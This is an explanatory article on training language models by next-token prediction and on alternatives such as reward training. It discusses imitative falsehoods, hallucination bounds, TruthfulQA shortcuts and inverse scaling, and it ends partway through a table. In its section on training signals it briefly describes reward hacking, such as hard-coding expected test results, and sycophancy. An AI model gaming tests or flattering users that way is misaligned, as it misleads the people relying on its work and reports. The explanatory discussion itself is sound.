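# Training language models to imitate web text, and the alternatives

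## What is a language model trained to copy, and what else could train it?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers build a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its probabilities fit a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Language models get most of their knowledge this way. Some researchers worry that this training teaches models the marks of good writing, such as a confident tone or a tidy format, instead of the accuracy and thought those marks are supposed to indicate. Developers can also train models in other ways, but each has its own problems.

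Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for five of the team's six models. The smallest model has a vocabulary of 64,256, so its tokenizer cuts the same page into more tokens.

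The text comes largely from web crawls, which are collections of pages that a program called a crawler has automatically visited and saved. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists text from Common Crawl, a public collection, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler gathered between about March 2013 and May 2026. The total is more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest bracket on the form. Before training, developers remove duplicates and apply quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that select pages for the training set. Some training text is synthetic, meaning that other models generated it, including about 10 trillion of the tokens that the K2 Team prepared for its models.

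### The next-token loss

Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to each token in a text, given the tokens before it. Raschka, a machine-learning author, gives the example "The sky is blue". The inputs are "The", "sky" and "is", and the targets are "sky", "is" and "blue", which is the same sequence shifted by one word. Because the targets come from the text itself, nobody has to label the data.

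The score is the prediction loss, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. For a text with $T$ targets,

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Lower is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sentence about the sky works out as follows.

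| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability from the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | sky | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| The sky | is | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| The sky is | blue | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The average loss is 2.01, which is what a model would get if it gave equal probability to about seven and a half tokens at each step. The training program then calculates how much each parameter contributed to the loss and adjusts each one slightly, so that "blue" would get a little more than 0.40 the next time.

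If the page had read "The sky is green", the same procedure would have raised the probability of "green". Raschka lists truth, naming sources and following instructions among the properties that the loss does not directly reward. The task still isn't shallow, since a model may have to keep track of variables to predict the next line of a computer program, or use a definition from several paragraphs earlier to continue a technical explanation. The K2 Team credits this kind of training with most of its models' knowledge and general language ability.

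### Why the best score goes to a copy

Take one context, such as the words "The capital of Australia is", and let $p_{\text{text}}$ be the distribution of tokens that follow it in the training text. The expected loss in that context splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{text}}}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = H(p_{\text{text}}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{text}} \,\|\, p_\theta).$$

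This follows from writing $-\log p_\theta(x)$ as $-\log p_{\text{text}}(x)$ plus $\log\left(p_{\text{text}}(x)/p_\theta(x)\right)$ and averaging both terms over the text. The first average is the entropy $H$, which measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can lower it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So a model reaches the lowest possible expected loss only by reproducing the distribution of the text exactly, errors included.

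Suppose that 70% of the training pages continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney", and that nothing earlier on a page indicates which it will be. A model that gives Canberra 0.70 and Sydney 0.30 has an expected loss of 0.61, which equals the entropy and is the lowest any model can achieve. A model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an expected loss of 1.39, although it is more likely to name the correct capital of Australia. If the first model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital, its answer is an imitative falsehood, which is a false statement that a model makes because such statements are likely in its training text.

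Real pages contain many hints about what kind of text they are. An encyclopedia entry looks different from a careless forum post, and a model that can tell them apart lowers its loss by giving Canberra nearly all the probability in the first case and less in the second. The best model therefore copies a separate distribution for every context, and the answer a user gets depends on which kind of page the prompt resembles. Actual models only approximate this ideal because their data and parameters are finite. They reproduce some passages word for word and elsewhere combine patterns into sentences that no page contained.

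### Base models and other training signals

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and consists mostly of next-token prediction on web text. It produces a base model, which continues text. This can look like answering when the prompt resembles a familiar document, such as a quiz with a blank after the last question, but the results are erratic with less familiar requests. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored 4.2% on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where blind guessing would have earned about 25%. After training on examples of instructions being followed, it scored 59.4%. A score so far below chance suggests that the base model mostly failed to give an answer in the required form, and the examples probably fixed that more than they taught it the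 subjects of the exam.

That extra round is supervised fine-tuning, which is part of post-training, the later stages that use demonstrations, judges' approval or checked outcomes. It is still imitation, meaning training to reproduce given text, whether web pages or chosen demonstrations. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives nearly the same formula for pretraining and fine-tuning. Both add up the log probabilities of the actual tokens, but fine-tuning takes the prompt as given and counts only the response tokens. The decomposition above also applies to fine-tuning, so a model that fit the demonstrations perfectly would copy the demonstrators.

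Demonstrations are one example of a training signal, also called supervision, which is whatever tells the model during training that one output is better than another. The main alternatives to raw web text are these:

| Signal | What supplies it | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen demonstrations | People or stronger models that write good responses | The probability the model gives to each token of the response |
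| Human preference | People who compare two outputs, usually through a second model fitted to their choices | How much people would like the output |
| AI judge | Another language model with instructions or a list of principles | The judge's opinion of the output |
| Automatic check | An answer key, or a program's tests | Whether the answer matches or the tests pass |
| Real events | The world, once a forecast comes due | How close the forecast came to what happened |
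| Agreement with itself | The model's other answers to the same question | Whether an answer matches the most common one |

Everything in the table after the first row is normally a reward, a number attached to an output. Training on rewards is called reinforcement learning. Its general objective, which Li and colleagues set beside the next-token loss, is the expected reward over the model's own outputs. With $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an output and $r$ for the reward,

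$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

The training program takes a prompt from the collection $D$, has the model generate several outputs (eight per prompt in Li and colleagues' experiments), scores each one, and adjusts the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. Outputs often begin with a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, but only the answer is scored when the program uses an answer key.

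Reward training differs from imitation mainly in that it scores text the model itself produces, while imitation scores the model against text that someone else wrote. The two can lead to different results even on the question about Australia. If an answer key gives a reward of 1 for Canberra and 0 for anything else, the expected reward equals the probability of Canberra, so the best model always answers Canberra, whatever the web pages contain. But if the reward comes from judges who believe that the capital is Sydney, the same objective favors a model that always answers Sydney. Imitation would still have kept Canberra at 70%. Developers can reduce this effect by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model, though Li and colleagues trained without one.

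Reward training also has a practical limit that imitation does not share. It cannot reinforce a good answer that the model never generates, so the model must already produce some good outputs. Li and colleagues had to fine-tune their base models on instructions before the rewards could have any effect.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check. Reward hacking is scoring well on the reward without doing what it was meant to measure, as when a program passes its tests because the model wrote the expected results into it. Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true, is a common risk when a model is rewarded for people's approval.

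### What developers combine, and in what order

Developers of current models use several of these signals in sequence. The K2 Team gives an unusually full account. It first trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, which took most of the computing power. Mid-training kept the same next-token objective but used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The team then used reinforcement learning, with outcomes scored by an automatic verifier, to train five separate copies, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer where appropriate. Finally, it merged the five copies into one model and fine-tuned it on demonstrations. This fine-tuning used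 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the volume of the first two stages, so most of the training text was still used to imitate broad collections.

According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia, 2026), mid-training is now usual in the strongest models. The steps after it vary more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek pretrained two models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, then trained a specialist for each domain, first on demonstrations and afterwards with rewards. DeepSeek combined the specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a single model generates its own outputs and learns to match the specialists' probabilities on them. This method doesn't fit neatly into either imitation or reward training, because the model learns from text it wrote itself but is still trained to resemble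 other models.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, finds the same pattern in two earlier model families, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Imitation first teaches the model the form of a good answer, and rewards then improve its judgment. DeepSeek-R1 went through this cycle twice, and its second round of imitation used the best outputs from the first round of rewards. The K2 Team's recipe puts demonstrations last, but its mid-training had already included examples of instruction following and of agents at work. In all three cases, next-token prediction on a broad collection of text comes before any reward.

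The companies behind the best-known closed models reveal less, but the data and methods they describe are similar. In its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web data, other datasets and synthetic data. It then post-trains the models toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and it also hires workers to choose between outputs. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next version's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the account of training. Google (2026), in its training summary for Gemini, lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human preference data for post-training. OpenAI lists synthetic data from its earlier models, users' conversations with its products where their settings allow it, and examples of office work that experienced professionals created.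 In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes efforts to improve the model's behavior through both the composition of the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning.

### Two kinds of misleading cue

Any of these signals can teach a model to rely on the wrong feature of a text, and this can happen in two ways.

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right output in the training data but has no bearing on why it is right. A schoolchild may notice that every word problem containing "altogether" on the class worksheets calls for addition. The child adds whenever the word appears and gets full marks, until a problem reads "Altogether there were twelve apples, and Sam ate five." The worksheets had unintentionally left out problems that use "altogether" but call for a different operation.

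A gamed cue is a sign of quality that writers or models produce because it is rewarded, so that it stops indicating quality. For example, when customers of an online shop leave honest ratings, five stars are good evidence that a kettle works. Once sellers learn that stars bring sales, some buy reviews, and the stars then mainly reflect how much a seller spends on marketing. Web pages carry many cues that their writers gamed before any model was trained on them. Reward training can create new ones, because it shifts the model's outputs toward whatever raises the score. If judges take length as a sign of care, answers can get longer without being more careful.

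## Why might copying text teach appearance instead of substance?

A model can pick up misleading cues from next-token prediction alone, before any training with rewards. The four main arguments for expecting this concern errors that many pages share, signs of quality that writers learn to fake, things that writers knew but left off the page, and facts too rare to learn. A common reply to all four is that predicting text well requires some grasp of what the text is about. This is a good reply, but it works much better against some of the arguments than others.

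### Errors that many pages share

In the Canberra and Sydney example, the best-scoring model copied the pages, including their errors, but most of the pages were right. Suppose instead that three of every four pages on a subject claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and that nothing earlier on a page indicates whether it will make this claim. The best predictor then gives the myth a probability of 0.75 and has an expected loss of 0.56 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), while a model that gives the truth a probability of 0.99 has an expected loss of 3.46 nats. Here, even a model that always picks its most probable answer repeats the myth.

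It matters whether the errors agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets, while in others a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. Krestnikov then measured the probability the model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score exactly 50%.

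A model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0% with random errors but 48.8% with the consistent false rule, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. Models of up to 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern, scoring 54% to 57% with random errors and about 50% with the consistent rule. When the false rule was more common in the examples, the model preferred it. It did so in 72% of comparisons when the rule supplied 60% of the examples, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

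A popular myth resembles the consistent rule, since every page that repeats it contains the same mistake. These results therefore support the argument in the case of myths and weaken it for scattered errors. However, they come from tiny models and school mathematics, and one false rule was an exception. It affected only the first multiplication in each problem, and the correct solution kept 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception, and has withdrawn an earlier claim that models favor truth in proportion to how complicated the false rule is.

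### Signs of quality that writers fake

Suppose that a collection has equal numbers of reliable and unreliable pages, and that 80% of the reliable ones and 20% of the unreliable ones have a confident style. The chance that a confident page is reliable is then

$$P(\text{reliable} \mid \text{confident}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

A model can better predict what a page will claim next if it uses the style. Suppose unreliable writers then notice that confidence attracts readers, and adopt the style at the same 80% rate. The formula now gives 0.5, the same estimate as without the style, but a model trained on the older text still uses 0.8.

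Training on newer text would stop the model from treating confidence as a sign of reliability, as long as something in that text reveals which pages were wrong. On the newer pages, a model that still gives a confident page a 0.8 probability of being reliable has an expected loss of 0.92 nats on that prediction, while one that lowers the probability to 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

Scientific writing seems to have changed in this way. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review. They used word patterns in the abstracts to find papers that a language model had probably helped to write, and measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. Among papers from 2023 onward, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication if the paper showed no signs of AI help,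 and a lower chance if it did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference followed the same pattern. The study can't establish the cause, because authors who use AI may differ from those who don't, and the detection method almost certainly misses text that authors edited heavily. Still, a model that had learned from older papers to associate elaborate prose with solid work would misjudge many recent ones.

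Models do learn cues like this. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them. One version might give a birth date, university and employer in the style of a newspaper, and another would give different ones in the style of a novel. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on both, then checked which facts the model gave a higher probability. It favored the newspaper's facts in 63.9% of cases, and facts from well-spelled text over those from badly spelled text in 59.5%, where 50% would mean no preference.

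Li, Cao and colleagues then added biographies in a neutral style. When these agreed with the newspapers and the novels equally often, the model no longer preferred the newspapers' facts. When they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten, it preferred the novels' facts. The people were fictional, so neither version was truer than the other. The model had apparently learned to treat formal style as a sign that a text agrees with the rest of the data, which is a good guide to truth only when the rest of the data is right.

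### Things that the writer knew

Writers usually know more than they put on the page. A museum curator who writes "painted in 1887" has the catalogue at hand, but the label doesn't mention it. A model trained on thousands of labels learns that they state a year without hedging, so it states one the same way even for a painting it has no information about.

This argument dates from 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and a short formula makes it exact. Let $h$ stand for what the writer knew and $x$ for the text. Then

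$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Generating text with probability $P(x)$ is equivalent to first sampling $h$ according to its probability, then writing as someone who had observed $h$ would. In effect, the model guesses what the catalogue entry says and writes as confidently as a curator who has read it.

Suppose the model gives 1887, 1888 and 1889 probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. These numbers may be perfectly calibrated, meaning that options with a probability of 40% are right about 40% of the time. But the reader sees only one year, stated flatly. If the model picks the year according to its probabilities, it will be right about 35% of the time, and the reader can't tell this from the wording. Writing "Probably 1887" would be more honest, but curators rarely write that on labels, so the model gives it a low probability.

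A similar problem arises when the model has more knowledge than the people it copies. It then produces questions it could already answer, or repeats mistakes it could have avoided. If a calculator is available, the model uses it about as often as its demonstrators did, whether it is better or worse than they are at arithmetic without one.

Developers who tried to put everything the writer knew into the prompt would probably miss some of it, because so much of that knowledge is implicit. The model would then fill the gap with a guess, without indicating that it had guessed. Choosing expert writers doesn't solve the problem either. Their demonstrations may be more accurate than a web page, but they also have more knowledge that the model lacks.

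### Facts too rare to learn

A language model trained on error-free text would still generate some false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a lower bound on how often a base model would do this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They published a later version in *Nature* (2026) as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. Then make a test in which half the items come from the training text, all of them valid, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It counts a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. Write $\text{err}$ for the probability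 that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid?") for the fraction of the test that it gets wrong. The bound is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training text they make up.

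A model can make two kinds of mistake on the test. It can count an error as valid because it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. That error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the rate at which the model generates errors as to its rate of mistakes on the test. Or the model can count a valid text as an error because it gives that text too low a probability. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold about as much total probability as they have in the training text. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The remaining probability must belong to errors.

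Next-token training tends to make $\delta$ small. If it were large, the model could lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down together. Kalai and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

Birthdays are the clearest case, because nothing about a person's name makes March 4 more likely than October 9. Assume that there is one way to write each date. Every person then has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Let $N$ be the number of birthday statements in the training text, and let $sr$, the singleton rate, be the fraction of them about people whose birthday appears only once. With a probability of at least 99%,

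$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Suppose there are 100 million birthday statements, 20% of them are one-offs, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The two correction terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the model gives a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate in this case is at most about 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

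The bound depends on people whose birthdays the model has seen because they indicate how many people it hasn't seen. The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If 20% of a sample consists of things that occurred once, then about 20% of further draws will be new. The model has no information about a new person's birthday, but to stay calibrated it must give specific dates about as often as the training text does.

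*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had earlier proved a similar result without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". The newer proof assumes that prompts come from the same distribution as the training text. This is unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when the assumption fails. The bound applies to models that fit the distribution of the text without having seen all of it. Other programs can avoid errors, for example by always answering "I don't know" or by reciting error-free pages at random.

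Country capitals appear so often in training text that their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Models also make few mistakes in grammar, spelling and politeness, which follow regular patterns. A few hundred examples are enough to learn what a sentence about a birthday looks like, but no number of examples will help a model predict the next person's date. This is probably the most direct reason to expect copying to teach form better than content. The bound doesn't explain every invention. Books and articles usually get several mentions on the web, yet models have often made up references to them, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models store such lists badly.

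### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know", since a post-trained model need not stay calibrated in the sense of the bound. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine worked this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

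They propose deducting points for errors and stating the rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than $t$ confident. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$.

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects developers' choices by having four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With one point deducted for each error, the method raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the penalty, the method raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30. On this account, models start guessing because they are trained to copy text, and they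 continue because of how developers select models.

### The reply that good prediction requires understanding

A model can predict text better if it represents what caused the text, as when it keeps track of the variables in a computer program. The writer is one of these causes. Someone who checks facts in the first paragraph will probably check them in the fifth, so a model can lower its loss by inferring early how reliable the writer is. A very good predictor of web text would then have to represent which claims are true, if only to predict which writers would make them.

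Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how much this can save. In their artificial world every text contains two facts. With probability $\rho$ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that recognizes from the first fact whether the text is truthful reduces its loss on the second by up to

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\ln\rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

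That is 0.69 nats when half the texts are truthful, and 0.06 when 99% are. Even at 99%, a model with a single layer memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, and after about 7,500 batches its internal numbers separated truthful texts from false ones. The texts had no style, so the model can't have relied on tone.

The same researchers looked for clustering in 2,913 real news articles. Two events from the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only loose support, since an event that didn't happen isn't the same as a false claim by a journalist.

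Their test of a real model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, is more informative. A simple classifier that read the model's internal numbers could tell true statements from false ones with over 95% accuracy, so the information was in the model. Yet when two false sentences came before a statement about which language someone speaks, the probability of the correct ending was about 4.5 times lower than after two true sentences. Shifting the internal numbers toward the pattern for true statements tended to raise that probability again.

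Next-token training rewards this behavior. Suppose careful writers wrote all the pages that deny the myth about the Great Wall, careless writers wrote all the others, and the model can tell the two apart after one paragraph. Telling them apart lowers the model's loss on the claim from 0.56 to nearly zero. But it also makes the model's answer worse after a careless first paragraph, because the probability it gives the myth rises from 0.75 to nearly 1.

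It is also unclear whether the internal signal tracks truth or agreement. Ravfogel and colleagues treat the most frequent answer in the training data as the true one, and describe the signal in earlier studies as consistency with the majority. If the signal tracks agreement, a myth on three-quarters of the pages might register as true. The experiment with newspapers and novels suggests that a model could avoid this error by giving extra weight to sources that agree with the rest of the data on most other matters.

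Some evidence suggests that models rank sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that credibility scores for screenshots of news pages ranged from +5.69 for the *New York Times* to −3.56 for the *Sun*. But models may make little use of such rankings. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a named news source had given a different figure. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the source's reliability had almost no effect on how far the models revised their answers. Its popularity had about twice as much effect, but that was still small. Newer and larger models were no better at favoring reliable sources, but simple instructions, such as rating the source before answering, helped somewhat. The experiment tested sources in prompts, so it is only indirect evidence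 about what models do with sources during pretraining.

### What is left of the four arguments

The argument from shared errors still holds, but it now applies mainly to what a model says and less to what it represents. A capable base model may well distinguish careful writers' claims from popular myths, but the loss does not train it to produce the careful claim when it continues a careless page. A larger model should therefore be better at continuing both kinds of page. As models grow, shared misconceptions, such as those in the TruthfulQA test, should persist longer than scattered mistakes.

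The reply most weakens the argument about faked cues. A model lowers its loss by dropping a cue that no longer works, and dates on pages could even help it treat the same style differently in 2015 and 2025. Faked cues can still mislead the model between a change in people's writing and the next round of training, or when nothing else on the web exposes the fake. If this is right, the errors should be worst on text newer than the training data, and retraining should reduce them.

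The reply hardly answers the argument about what the writer knew. A perfect model of the curator would include the fact that the curator had read the catalogue, but not the catalogue's contents. The model's false statements should therefore sound as confident as its true ones, especially in kinds of writing where people work from records. Demonstrations full of facts the model doesn't know should also encourage bluffing. An experiment that Kalai and colleagues cite gives some support for this. Fine-tuning on new information at first lowered a model's rate of false statements and later raised it.

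Understanding doesn't help with a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text, so the argument from rare facts still holds for base models. It also makes the most precise prediction, that the error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the text, however clean the text is. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirm the link. After post-training, a model can abstain instead of guessing, and how often it does depends on how its developers score it.

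## What shortcuts have been found in trained models?

A shortcut is a rule that usually gives the right output without the knowledge or reasoning that a task calls for. Researchers find shortcuts by writing questions that the shortcut would get wrong. Such questions have shown models repeating popular myths, answering from the pattern of a sentence instead of its meaning, and following paths through a graph without planning them. Newer models have overcome some of these problems, which don't all have the same cause.

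### Popular misconceptions

The best-known test of imitative falsehoods is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The researchers tested a first batch of questions on their target model, the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), dropped those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful, and they scored separately whether each answer was informative.

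The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. It gave answers that were both false and informative 42% of the time, compared with 6% for the person. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

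The small model's answer was true but useless, so part of its advantage came from saying very little. That can't explain why larger models also did worse on the multiple-choice version, where models assigned probabilities to fixed answers. Odd phrasing doesn't explain the larger models' worse results either, because they did better on control questions that had the same syntax but didn't involve misconceptions. The most likely explanation is that the larger models were better at copying what people write, including the myths.

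The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the test's creators, reports that scores now seem to rise with size even among base models, but leaves open whether this holds for freely written answers. Post-training also helps, since chat models score well above base models that match them on tests of general ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the comparison, was probably close to human performance on a new two-choice version. The questions have been public since 2021, so some of the improvement may come from training text that discusses them.

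More pretraining doesn't reliably teach a model to judge claims by whether they are true rather than whether they sound true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt contained labeled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The examples fit two rules, "is it true?" and "does it sound true?", so only the test claims could show which one the model was applying. As pretraining went on, the model switched back and forth between the rules instead of settling on the first. These results show which rule the model applied by default, and it may well have had the knowledge to apply the other.

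### Shortcuts in the test itself

A model can score well on TruthfulQA without knowing which answers are true. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. For example, if two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only right answer. The benchmark's creators made a two-choice version that prevents this shortcut. Models' scores on the two versions were closely correlated, which suggests that few models had been using it.

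The paired answers still differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature. According to the project's web page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about myths, because the correct answer is often "No".

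*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and other popular benchmarks by looking only at the answer choices. According to Namjoo and colleagues, a small model trained to do this scored 83% on the two-choice version of TruthfulQA. Part of that score probably reflects knowledge, since a reader can often recognize a myth from the answer alone.

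To test the effect of the stylistic cues, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced them. Their classifier scored 52.2% on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs. The ranking of fourteen open-weight models barely changed, so the cues probably don't explain why some models do better than others. But models do learn the cues if they are trained on the test. The researchers wrote new questions with the cues reversed, so that the false answers looked like typical true ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 26.7% on these, well below chance, after training on the full test, and 45.0% after training on the cleaned version. *HalluLens* (2025) points out that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also wrong or out of date. Small differences between high scores therefore mean little.

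### Tasks on which larger models did worse

TruthfulQA raised the question of what else gets worse as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to collect examples. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes. No entry won a higher prize, in part because many of the tasks didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter in practice. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time. The researchers proposed four causes:

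| Proposed cause | Example task | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text outweighs the instructions | Complete "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | "fonder" |
| The model imitates people's mistakes | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | No |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Say whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon | Dog |
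| The examples in the prompt are misleading | Judge a bet that had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, but happened to win | It was a good bet |

The beagle question suggests why a decline might later reverse. The smallest models can't handle the format, so they guess. Larger ones can connect "beagle" with "dog" but overlook the "not", so they score below chance. A model good enough to account for the "not" should get the answer right.

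Several tasks followed this U-shaped course. An earlier analysis of Google's PaLM models found it on 7 of the 11 tasks, though McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of those 7 the largest PaLM models still did worse than small ones. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the question about John's pet and on the bets, but it scored below chance on the altered quotations. The pet task was also flawed because its correct answer was always "Yes", so a small model biased toward "Yes" would get full marks without using any logic.

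Post-training didn't always help. In one task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake, and this tendency was stronger in models fine-tuned with human ratings, even though that fine-tuning was partly meant to make them follow instructions.

Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 7.7% of the benchmark problems it covers, but we can't tell from that figure alone how many of the failures come from imitation.

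### Sentence patterns that stand in for a subject

A model can also use grammar as a cue. The question "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb, in that order. If most training questions with this pattern are about geography, a model could answer "France" from the pattern and the name, and ignore the other words.

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with five kinds of prompt. A model that responds to a prompt's meaning should answer "France" to the exact, synonym and paraphrase prompts below, but the antonym and disfluent prompts give no basis for that answer. The table also gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, in the controlled experiment described below. Accuracy is how often the model named the linked item, even when the prompt no longer made sense.

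| Prompt | Paris example | Accuracy within the subject | Accuracy across subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
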